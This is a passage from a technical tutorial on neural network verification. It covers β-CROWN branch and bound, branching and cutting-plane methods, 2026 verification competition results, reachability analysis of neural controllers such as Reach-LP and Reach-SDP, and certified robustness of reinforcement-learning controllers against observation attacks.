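The verifier can therefore bound c − βz over the whole ball. The only change to the backward pass is that it subtracts β from the coefficient of z when the substitution reaches that neuron. If the case assumes z ≤ 0, it adds β instead. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and β = 0 ignores the assumption. Gradient ascent adjusts the β values together with the slopes. With l and u fixed, the best β values and slopes again give the linear program's bound, now with the split constraints included.

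A small example shows what β contributes. Let x lie between −2 and 2, and let

c = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The three ReLU terms form a tent of height 1 centred at zero, which c subtracts from 1.5, so the true minimum is 0.5. Without a split, the upper lines of the first and third neurons are 3(x + 2)/4 and (x + 2)/4, and the lower line of the second is αx. Together they give

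c ≥ −0.5 + (2α − 1)x.

The best slope is 0.5, and the bound is −0.5, which proves nothing.

Now split the second neuron. In the active case, x ≥ 0 and the neuron's output is exactly x. Recomputing l and u for this case shows that the first neuron is active too, and that the third receives a value between −1 and 1, so its upper line is x/2. The result is

c ≥ 0.5 + x/2.

Over the whole interval from −2 to 2, the right-hand side falls to −0.5, no better than before. Subtracting βx with β = 0.5 leaves the constant 0.5, which is the exact minimum. In the inactive case, the bound is 0.5 − x/2, and adding 0.5x gives 0.5 again, so one split proves that c is positive.

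A linear-program solver would find the same bounds, but it works on each case separately, while a graphics processor can run the backward passes for many cases in one batch. Wang and colleagues reported that branch and bound ran up to three orders of magnitude faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs.

### What to split

A verifier can also split the range of an input. This narrows the range of every neuron that depends on that input, but it is impractical with thousands of inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to its developers in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. CORA splits both at the same time. Splitting inputs matters more in a control loop, where the network usually has few inputs.

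When a verifier splits neurons, the order matters a great deal. A poor choice near the top of the search tree leaves two problems that are almost as hard as the original, so the verifier does much of its work twice. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used ways of choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR scores every unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching, the best rule previously available in α,β-CROWN, tries splitting each of the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores, computes the actual bounds, and keeps the best split.

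Davis and colleagues extend this trial to two levels of splits. Since that is expensive, they do it only near the top of the tree, where a good choice affects everything below. In Marabou, their score counts how many other neurons become stable. If a neurons become stable in one half and b in the other, the split scores

ab/(a + b + 1).

The formula gives about 0.8 for nine in one half and one in the other, and 2.3 for five in each. It scores an even division higher because the verifier has to finish both halves, and the harder one can take most of the time. Looking ahead sped up both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, with up to 57% more problems solved.

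The trial splits can also show facts that hold without any split. If a neuron's lower limit l is 0.1 in one half and 0.3 in the other, then 0.1 is a valid lower limit over both halves, so the neuron is always active. Marabou can fix such neurons as active immediately. Davis and colleagues did not do this in α,β-CROWN because CROWN chooses the lower line by comparing u with −l, so tightening either limit can change the chosen line and loosen later bounds. The same jump causes trouble in certified training.

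GenBaB, a later addition to α,β-CROWN, handles smooth functions, which have no active and inactive cases, by splitting their input range at a chosen point. For tanh between −2 and 2, CROWN's two lines are up to 0.40 apart. After a split at 0, two parallel lines 0.28 apart can enclose the curve from 0 to 2, and after another split at 1, the distance is 0.08 from 0 to 1. The multiplier works as before, with z − p in place of z for a split at p. The same approach works for products and sines, which appear in the equations of physical systems.

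GenBaB chooses among such splits by estimating the output bound each would give. As Shmuel and Katz explain, it takes linear bounds on the output in terms of the neuron being split and inserts the known limits on that neuron's input. This avoids a full backward pass for every candidate. Shmuel and Katz adapted this score to choose the neurons for their joint constraints, since a neuron worth splitting is also one whose separate relaxation is too loose.

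### Cutting planes

Search can also be combined with joint constraints. In integer programming, a cutting plane is an inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any solution of the original problem. The constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ is an example. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in 2022, adds such inequalities to the backward pass in the same way as splits. The pass multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative multiplier and adds the result to the quantity it is bounding. The only difference is that a split changes the coefficient of one neuron, while a cutting plane can change those of many. GCP-CROWN takes its inequalities from an integer programming solver, which generates them during its own search.

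BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues published in 2024, gets them from the verifier's search. Recall that the exact encoding by Tjeng and colleagues gives each unstable neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose the search has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern in at least one place, so

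a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1.

A relaxation allows fractional values, and this inequality excludes combinations such as a₁ = a₂ = 0.9 and a₃ = 0.1, for which the left side is 1.7. The inequality therefore tightens the bounds in parts of the tree that the search has not yet reached. BICCOS also tests whether the proof still works with fewer of the splits, because an inequality built from fewer splits excludes more combinations.

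Solvers for logical formulas have long learned from dead ends in a similar way, and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, bases its design on them. Most verifiers discard what they have learned after each problem. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues keep it for related questions about the same network. This works because a pattern of active and inactive neurons that no input in one ball can produce is also impossible in any smaller ball inside it. A search for the largest certifiable ε, for instance, involves many such related questions.

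### The 2026 competition

The annual competition compares these methods on hardware of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks between them. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the maximum is 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
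| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple shows roughly how much a verifier can do without search. Kaulen wrote it as a baseline that runs projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns no answer if none of them settles the question. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of search, because SuperSimple ran on CPUs and α,β-CROWN on a GPU. The difference also varies widely between benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121. On image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139.

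The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. In their competition entry they call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model mostly writes from people's descriptions of what they want. Most of Vibecheck's components are known methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming. Wehbe and Bak describe its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new".

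Vibecheck finished less than 3% behind a tool that researchers at several universities had developed over years, and it received no penalty for a wrong answer. Bak's group also entered its older verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh with 489.3 points. Because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and on only about half of the benchmarks, the difference in score does not measure the AI's contribution. Still, two people with an AI model took two months to combine much of what the field has published into a competitive program. A good score does not prove that a verifier is sound, whether it was written with an AI or by hand.

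### Which networks are now routine

The last column of this table shows the share of tasks that α,β-CROWN decided, with either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| MalBeWare, malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| MetaRoom, objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
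| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifiers | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks, where Reluplex needed 110 hours for a single property. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 tasks within time limits that averaged just under two minutes per task. α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds or less. Faster hardware accounts for some of this improvement.

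Verifying ReLU classifiers with a few million parameters is now routine for small perturbation sets, though not for every image. The competition also included 60 deliberately difficult tasks on networks from certified training. In earlier runs, α,β-CROWN had failed to decide 18 of them within 1,000 seconds and needed more than 100 seconds for another 18. In the competition it decided 38 of the 60.

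The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are much smaller than VGG-16, but they multiply computed values together and use softmax, which involves exponentials and division, and these operations are harder to relax than a ReLU. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold. It received full points because nobody produced a counterexample, but no other tool proved more than 123 of them. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons jump between −1 and 1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 tasks, and no tool proved any property.

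One of the hardest benchmarks for most tools has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Its tasks come from proofs that a system with a neural controller settles at its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, while the other tools proved none.

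## 2018 to 2021: bounding the controller and the plant together

Most early closed-loop experiments used small controllers, with between 10 and 64 hidden neurons, and the methods of 2018 could bound a single pass through such a network quite well. Tools such as CORA could already compute reachable sets for plants without a neural network. The obvious first design was to connect the two, with one program bounding the controller's output and another computing the plant's reachable set forward in time.

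### Bounding the controller first

Two early papers took this route. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) treats plants that switch between several linear models and uses operations on polytopes (sets with flat faces) to find the outputs of a ReLU controller. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) divides the controller's input set into small boxes, bounds the outputs for each, and combines these bounds with existing methods for plants described by differential equations.

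Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, give the procedure in its general form. The controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. For each interval, the verifier does the following:

1. It bounds the network's output over the current set of states. This gives a set of possible controls.
2. It passes both sets to a tool for the plant. The tool computes every state that the plant can reach by the end of the interval if it starts anywhere in the set of states and receives any control in the set of controls.
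3. It uses the result as the set of states for the next interval.

For the first step, Xiang and colleagues divide the input set into pieces and apply interval arithmetic to each, using simulations to decide which pieces to split further. They run the network on random inputs and draw a box around the outputs. If the interval bound for a piece lies inside this box, splitting the piece cannot tighten the final output range, so they stop. They keep halving the other pieces until each bound fits inside the box or the piece reaches a minimum size. On a network that predicts the position of a robot arm, this took 397 pieces and 0.14 seconds, compared with 16,384 pieces and 4.4 seconds for a uniform grid that gave the same output range.

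They then verified a cruise controller with 40 tanh neurons. The car in front brakes, and the controlled car has to keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its current speed. The controller acts every 0.2 seconds, and the proof covers the first five seconds. The cars start at least 83 metres apart, about 30 metres more than the rule requires at the controlled car's starting speed, so even fairly loose bounds could prove the property.

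### Why separate bounds grow

The second step allows every control at every state. If the cruise controller brakes when the gap is small and accelerates when it is large, the calculation also includes a car that accelerates when the gap is small, even though the real controller never does this. The set of controls is correct, but the calculation no longer tracks which control belongs to which state.

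Tighter bounds on the network cannot fix this. Suppose a plant has one state and follows x⁺ = ax + u, where x⁺ is the next state, u is the control and a is at least 1, so the plant does not settle without control. If the states fill an interval of width w and the controls fill one of width v, analyzing the network and the plant separately gives an interval of width aw + v for the next state. This width is never smaller than w, even if the bounds on the controls are exact. Separate analysis therefore cannot show that any controller shrinks the interval of states for such a plant.

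The error is largest for strong controllers. With a = 1, u = −kx and k between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the width of the true interval by 1 − k and the width of the computed interval by 1 + k. When k = 1, the controller brings every state to zero in one step, but the computed interval doubles in width.

### Reach-LP

CROWN computes linear bounds on the network's output and converts them to numbers in its last step. An analysis that treats the controller and the plant separately uses only those numbers. Everett and colleagues instead keep the linear functions, combine them with the plant's equations, and then find the extreme values. Their method, Reach-LP, is named after the linear programs it solves.

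Suppose that the plant is linear and free of noise, x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x), with known matrices A and B, and that the current state lies in a set X. One step of Reach-LP then works as follows:

1. **Bound the controller over X.** CROWN supplies matrices and vectors such that G_L·x + g_L ≤ π(x) ≤ G_U·x + g_U for every x in X.
2. **Choose a face of the next set.** Each face is a limit on a·x⁺ for some direction a. With a = (1, 0), for example, it is the largest value of the first coordinate.
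3. **Pick a bound for each control by its sign.** Multiplying the plant's equation by a gives a·x⁺ = aAx + (aB)π(x), where the row vector aB has one entry per control. As in CROWN's backward pass, a positive entry calls for the upper bound on that control and a negative entry for the lower bound. Call the chosen rows G and g.
4. **Substitute.** The control disappears, which leaves a·x⁺ ≤ m·x + d, with m = a(A + BG) and d = aBg.
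5. **Maximise m·x + d over X.** If X is a polytope, this is a linear program. If X is a box with centre x₀ and half-widths εᵢ, the maximum is m·x₀ + d + Σᵢ εᵢ|mᵢ|.

The matrix A + BG contains the effect of the plant and of the controller on the same state, so the two can cancel.

The standard test plant, the double integrator, shows how much this matters. It is a mass on a line, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and an acceleration u that the controller sets once per second:

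x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u.

Let both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that CROWN has bounded the control between −0.4x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 and −0.4x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. As a plain number, the control can then be as high as 1.5, and separate analysis gives the next velocity an upper limit of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Reach-LP substitutes the upper line and gets

x₂⁺ ≤ x₂ + (−0.4x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = −0.4x₁ + 0.1,

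which is at most 0.5. The old velocity has cancelled. For the position, the limit falls from 2.75 to 1.35.

The direction a = (1, −1) limits x₁⁺ − x₂⁺, which equals x₁ − 0.5u. Because u has a negative coefficient, the lower line applies and gives a limit of 1.75. The limits on the separate coordinates would allow 1.35 + 0.5 = 1.85, so this slanted face cuts off a corner of the box. More faces give a tighter set, but Everett and colleagues report that run time grows in proportion to the number of faces.

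The formula for boxes gives the same sets as a linear-program solver in much less time. It reduced the run time from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds for five steps of the double integrator, and from 2.4 to 0.11 seconds for two seconds of flight with a quadrotor model that has six state variables.

Real actuators have limits, so the plant receives the network's output clipped to the range from u_min to u_max. Clipping is nonlinear, but Everett and colleagues reproduce it exactly with two more ReLUs, an idea they take from Reach-SDP. One ReLU raises outputs below u_min to u_min, and the other, turned upside down, lowers those above u_max to u_max. The linear lower bounds on these two ReLUs need a slope of zero, since any other slope would let the relaxed control exceed its limits.

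### A loop worked by hand

Two ReLUs can reproduce the controller −0.5x from the earlier feedback loop:

π(x) = −½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x).

With x⁺ = x + π(x) and x between −r and r, the next state is x/2, so its true radius is r/2. But both neurons are unstable, so a relaxation may not find this radius.

Separate analysis gives a radius of 1.5r, as before, although intervals bound the control exactly, between −r/2 and r/2.

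For joint analysis, give both neurons' lower lines the same slope α. An upper bound on π needs the lower line αx for the first neuron, whose coefficient is negative, and the upper line (r − x)/2 for the second:

π(x) ≤ −½αx + ¼(r − x) = r/4 − (¼ + ½α)x.

Adding x gives

x⁺ ≤ r/4 + (¾ − ½α)x.

The coefficient of x is positive for every α from 0 to 1, so the maximum is at x = r and equals (1 − α/2)r. By symmetry, the lower bound is −(1 − α/2)r. Setting α = 1 gives the exact radius, r/2.

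The same line also bounds the control alone, but the coefficient of x is then negative, so the maximum is at x = −r and equals (1 + α)r/2. This bound is exact at α = 0 and twice the true maximum at α = 1. The slope that gives the tightest bound on the control therefore gives the loosest bound on the next state, and vice versa. A verifier that optimises its slopes has to optimise them for the next state.

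Separate analysis overestimates the maximum next state because it adds the highest control, which occurs at the left end of the interval, to the rightmost state. The true maximum occurs at the right end, where the control is lower.

Starting from r = 1, five steps give these radii:

| Step | True | Separate | Joint, α = 0 | Joint, α = 0.5 | Joint, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
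| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.563 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.031 |

Analyzing the controller and the plant separately overestimates the radius by another factor of three at every step, so after five steps the radius is 243 times too large. The slopes in the last three columns come from real methods. In this example, DeepPoly's rule gives a slope of 0, parallel lines give 0.5, and CROWN's rule gives 1.

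If a verifier uses CROWN's slope to bound the control alone, the control's range doubles, and so does the radius at each step, reaching 32 after five steps. Joint analysis with the same lines gives 0.031. The results differ by a factor of 1,024 only because the first calculation reduces the linear function to a number before adding the plant, while the second does so afterwards.

### Reach-SDP

Before Reach-LP, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, had already analysed the controller and a linear plant together, but with the quadratic description of ReLUs from semidefinite relaxations. They put the state, the outputs of all neurons and the number 1 into one long vector and write three quadratic expressions in it:

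- The first is non-negative whenever the state lies in the current set.
- The second is non-negative whenever the neurons' outputs are what the network would really compute.
- The third is at most zero exactly when the next state lies on the right side of a proposed face.

Suppose the sum of the three is never positive for any vector. In a real run of the system, the first two are non-negative, so the third is at most zero and the next state lies on the correct side of the face. The sum is never positive if its matrix has no positive eigenvalues, a condition that a semidefinite program can enforce. The solver adjusts multipliers in the first two expressions to bring the face as close to the true set as possible, solving one program per face. The next set can also be an ellipsoid, in which case the solver minimises its volume.

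The two-neuron loop is small enough to write out such a proof. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), so that x⁺ = x − ½h₁ + ½h₂. Then

r/2 − x⁺ = (r² − x²)/(4r) + (h₁ − x)/2 − h₂(h₂ + x)/(2r) + [(r − x − h₂)² + h₂²]/(4r).

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that the two sides are always equal. The first term is non-negative because x lies between −r and r. The second is non-negative because a ReLU's output is never below its input. The third is zero because h₂ is either 0 or −x, and the last is a sum of squares. So x⁺ is at most r/2, which is the exact answer. The solver finds the best multipliers for this proof, such as 1/(4r), and no one has to choose a slope.

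Hu and colleagues tested the method on controllers that imitate model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. Their network for the double integrator had 15 hidden neurons and learned from 2,420 examples. They proved that whenever the mass starts at a position between 2.5 and 3 with a speed of at most 0.25, the network brings it to within 0.25 of the origin in six steps, and its speed never exceeds 1 on the way. Each computed set had eight faces.

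Hu and colleagues used ellipsoids for the quadrotor because good directions for a polytope's faces are hard to choose in higher dimensions. The controller had 64 hidden neurons, and the proof covers one second of flight, in ten steps, from a small ellipsoid of starting states to a target region. To make the quadrotor's dynamics linear, they treated the tangents of its pitch and roll angles as the controls instead of the angles themselves. Most nonlinear plants don't allow such a substitution.

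The semidefinite programs take much longer to solve as the network grows. Everett and colleagues trained controllers for the double integrator with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. With ten layers, Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds for every network.

### Splitting the starting set

The verifier can use the time that Reach-LP saves to split the starting set into cells. It follows each cell separately through all the steps and takes the union of the results. Smaller cells tighten the bounds on the controller.

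In the two-neuron loop, a single cut at zero makes joint analysis exact with any slope, because each neuron is then stable in both halves. Separate analysis improves slowly as cells are added, because the width of each cell still grows by half at every step, although its centre moves correctly. With N equal cells, the radius after five steps is about 0.031 + 7.56/N, so 16 cells give 0.50, and it takes about 2,400 to come within 10% of the true value.

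Partitioning scales poorly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into four gives 16 cells for the double integrator, which has two state variables, and 4,096 for the quadrotor, which has six. At 0.11 seconds per cell, the quadrotor would take about seven and a half minutes.

Without splitting, Reach-LP scales well to many dimensions. Everett and colleagues ran it in about 25 seconds on a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three controls. Halving the range of every state variable would produce about 2 × 10^81 cells, but Everett notes that splitting can still help with a large system if only some of its states are uncertain.

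A verifier can also split only where it helps. Everett and colleagues adapt simulation guidance to whole trajectories. They simulate the closed loop from random starting states and draw a box around the simulated states at each step. They then repeatedly halve the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond these boxes. The result is sound even if the simulations miss the worst case, because the cells still cover every starting state. In high dimensions, though, far too many cells may still need splitting.

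### The double-integrator comparison

Everett compares these methods over five steps of the double integrator, using a controller that has two layers of five ReLUs each. The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1, so 0 is a perfect result. The last column converts this error into the average factor by which each side of the set is too long.

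| Method | Time in seconds | Error | Factor per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, CROWN bounds on the control | 0.023 | 654,556 | 809 |
| Separate, intervals with guided splitting | 0.888 | 70,218 | 265 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 | 40 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 | 5.9 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 | 14 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670.26 | 12 | 3.6 |

The first and third rows use the same kind of bounds on the network and take about the same time, but the joint analysis in the third row reduces the error by a factor of 412. The method of Xiang and colleagues, in the second row, bounds the controller more tightly than the first row does, but reduces the error only by a factor of nine. Separate analysis cannot shrink the area of a set for this plant, because the plant without control shears a set of states but preserves its area, and separate analysis applies every control at every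 state, which can only add to that area.

Reach-LP is 2,500 times faster than Reach-SDP but has 7.7 times the error. With 16 cells, Reach-LP has about a sixth of Reach-SDP's error and is 162 times faster. These ratios are calculated from the table. The tutorial's text and the table's caption give different ratios, and the text gives a speed-up of 4,000 for the version with 16 cells. Reach-SDP with 16 cells is the most accurate of the six but takes more than eleven minutes to compute five steps of a two-dimensional system.

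The exact ratios are weak evidence because they come from one small example. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) reports an earlier comparison on the same plant with a network of the same size. There, Reach-LP had an error of 848 without splitting and 20 with 16 cells, while Reach-SDP had an error of 206, almost the same as in the later table. The methods rank in the same order in both comparisons.

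A computed set with an error of 207 can still be small enough to be useful, because the controller draws the true states into a tiny region. In the earlier comparison, the position had to stay below 0.35 and both coordinates had to end within 0.25 of zero. Reach-SDP proved this, as did both versions with 16 cells. Only Reach-LP without splitting failed. The same is true of the two-neuron loop. With a slope of 0.5, the computed radius after five steps is 0.237, which is nearly eight times the true radius but would still fit inside a goal with a radius of 0.25.

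All six methods became looser with every step. Reach-LP's factor of 40 per side after five steps is roughly a doubling at each step. Joint analysis preserves the link between state and control within a step, but it then stores the result as a box or polytope, and the next step starts from that set alone. Everett and colleagues suggest computing the sets for several steps at once as a possible remedy.

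### Working backwards from the goal

Everett and colleagues use the same linear bounds to work backwards from a fixed target set, finding starting states from which the controller is guaranteed to reach it in one step. One can often run a conventional plant's equations backwards, but a ReLU network has no inverse, because its neurons return zero for every negative input.

The method avoids inverting the network. It first ignores the controller and uses linear programs to find a box containing every state from which some permitted control would reach the target. It then uses CROWN to compute linear lower and upper bounds on the real controller over this box, and keeps only the states from which every control between those bounds leads into the target. The real control lies between the bounds, so it takes all of these states into the target. Looser bounds now make the computed set too small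 instead of too large.

In the two-neuron loop, let the target be the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and the permitted controls range from −1 to 1. The controller halves the state, so the next state is in the target exactly when x is between −1 and 1. The initial box runs from −1.5 to 1.5, since a control of −1 would bring x = 1.5 to the edge of the target. With r = 1.5 and α = 1, the upper bound on the next state is 0.375 + 0.25x, which is within the target only for x up to 0.5. The lower bound likewise requires x to be at least −0.5, so the method finds only half of the safe starting states. Splitting the box at zero makes the bounds exact and recovers all of them.

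The initial box is often large because it must allow for every permitted control, so splitting matters even more here than in the forward direction. On the double integrator, a 2 × 2 grid left clear gaps in the set of safe starting states. Finer grids, up to 16 × 16, filled in much more of the set.

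## From 2019: controllers whose observations are attacked

The reachable-set examples so far assumed that the controller sees the true state. A real controller receives a measurement, which sensor noise or an attacker can change, while the plant still moves from its true state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t) + e(t))), with each error e(t) inside a known bound.

Attacks on a controller's observations extend adversarial examples from image classification to closed-loop control. The attacker cannot disturb the plant directly, but can alter the network's input so that it outputs a bad action. Unlike an image misclassification, a bad action also changes the network's next input.

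### One wrong push

Suppose that x measures how far a pole leans, and that the controller pushes it one way or the other at every step:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.3 or u = 0.3.

The pole has fallen once x exceeds 3. Pushing against the lean brings it back from any x below 1.5. At x = 1.05, the correct push reduces x to 0.96, and further correct pushes bring the pole upright. Suppose the network has an adversarial example near 1.05 and the attacker uses it once. The network pushes the wrong way, and x rises to 1.56. After that, the network receives the true state and always pushes the right way, but x still grows to 1.572, then 1.586, and the pole falls 18 steps after the mistake.

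The pole falls in this run even though 18 of the 19 decisions could have been certified, meaning proved safe from any small change in the observation that would reverse the push. For a classifier, 18 out of 19 would be a certified accuracy of 95%.

If every decision along a run has a certificate, an attacker cannot change any action, so in a deterministic plant the run stays the same. But this argument covers only one starting state and requires a finite set of actions. If the action is continuous, such as a torque, almost any change in the observation alters it slightly, and the system drifts into states that need their own certificates.

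### CARRL: the best worst case

A verifier can answer "unknown" about an image, but a controller must still choose an action. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses bounds to make that choice. Its method, CARRL, works with a deep Q-network, which has one output per action. The output Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Normally the controller takes the action with the highest Q.

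CARRL assumes that the observation ŝ differs from the true state by at most ε, so the true state lies in a ball of radius ε around ŝ. It then picks

the action a with the largest Q_l(ŝ, a), where Q_l(ŝ, a) ≤ Q(s, a) for every s in the ball.

Fast-Lin supplies a linear lower bound Q(s, a) ≥ m·s + d, and its minimum over a box has the usual closed form:

Q_l(ŝ, a) = m·ŝ + d − Σᵢ εᵢ|mᵢ|.

Each input has its own limit εᵢ because a robot's inputs have different units and some are known exactly.

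For example, suppose the predicted value is 0.8 for driving straight and 0.7 for swerving, and that over the ball the first can vary by 0.2 either way and the second by only 0.02. An ordinary Q-network drives straight. CARRL compares the lower bounds, 0.6 and 0.68, and swerves. It also reports that this choice loses at most 0.32 in value, because the best action for the true state is worth at most 1.0, the highest upper bound, and swerving is worth at least 0.68.

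This certificate covers only one decision. The network learned Q from accurate observations, so Q predicts what happens if no later observations are attacked. The certificate also assumes the network's Q is correct, which training does not guarantee.

When a sensor is noisy, a guarantee for one decision can mean little over a run. For a sensor with Gaussian errors, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) suggests setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers 95.45% of readings. If the errors are independent, the chance that 200 readings all stay within that limit is only about 1 in 11,000.

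### What CARRL gained and lost

The main test used a simulated robot that moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 heading changes to avoid another moving agent. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. The attacker could shift the observed position of the other agent by up to 0.23 metres. Collisions fell as the assumed ε grew, and the reward rose until ε reached about 0.1.

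Lütjens and colleagues report that, without an attack, an ε in this range reduced the reward only marginally. Above about 0.1 to 0.2 the reward dropped sharply, and with ε = 2 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, although its observations were accurate. Performance drops at large ε because the linear bounds loosen as the ball grows, and because a large ball contains states unlike any in training, where the predicted values are unreliable. Even with perfect values, a robot may stop or flee if it considers a collision possible after every action.

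Tighter bounds help with the first problem. In one example Everett reports, splitting the set of possible positions let the robot reach its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9, still without a collision. For ε below 0.1, though, the choice of relaxation hardly mattered, since a full linear program led to the same action as Fast-Lin more than 99% of the time.

On a pole-balancing task with a maximum reward of 200, an attack of size 0.075 on all four inputs reduced the ordinary network's reward to 105. CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. Under random noise of up to 0.25, the reward fell from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180.

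Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL on the video game Pong, with an attacker who shifts the ball's observed position down by up to seven pixels. CARRL needs no relaxation here because it runs the network once for each possible ball position and takes the true minimum. The reward was highest when CARRL assumed a shift about equal to the real one, and fell when it assumed a larger shift.

Bounds add little delay. In the collision task, choosing an action took 1.85 milliseconds on average instead of 0.30.

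The attacks in the first two tasks were weak by the standards of image classification. They took a single gradient step, were chosen to affect only the current decision, and targeted the ordinary network rather than CARRL. Many defences for classifiers had passed such tests and later failed. Although the bounds on Q hold against any attacker, the measured rewards are evidence only about the attacks used in these tasks.

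### Training with the bounds

CARRL leaves the network as it is, but *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) changes the training, much as certified training does for classifiers. The paper formalises the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In the state-adversarial version, an adversary can show the agent any state in a small set around the true one, while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state.

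For a Q-network, let a* be the action with the highest value at the true state s. Training adds the penalty

max(−c, largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)),

where the largest value runs over all observations ŝ in the ball and all actions a other than a*. A relaxation gives an upper bound on this value. If the bound is negative, a* wins at every permitted observation, so the decision has a certificate. The constant c stops training from enlarging the margin forever. For continuous controls, the penalty instead measures how far the control can move.

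In Pong, changes of one brightness step out of 255 made an ordinary network lose every point, for a score of −21. The network trained with the penalty won every point and scored 21. It had a certificate for practically every decision in Pong, but for fewer than half in another game, RoadRunner. In Freeway, it scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for the ordinary network.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved a bound for whole runs. Let δ be the largest change that an attack can make to the probability of any set of actions, at any state. The attack then lowers the expected total reward by at most

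2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R·δ,

where R is the largest reward in absolute value and γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward cannot exceed 100, and the factor in front of δ is 19,802. The bound therefore says nothing unless δ is below about 0.5%. For a controller that always takes its single best action, δ is either 0 or 1, so the theorem helps only if every decision at every state has a certificate.

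RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, combines the ordinary loss with a loss computed from interval bounds. One version of this second loss penalises overlap between the bounds of different actions, weighted by how much worse the wrong action would be. Networks trained with RADIAL did better than those from earlier methods over a range of attack strengths, and took less computation to train.

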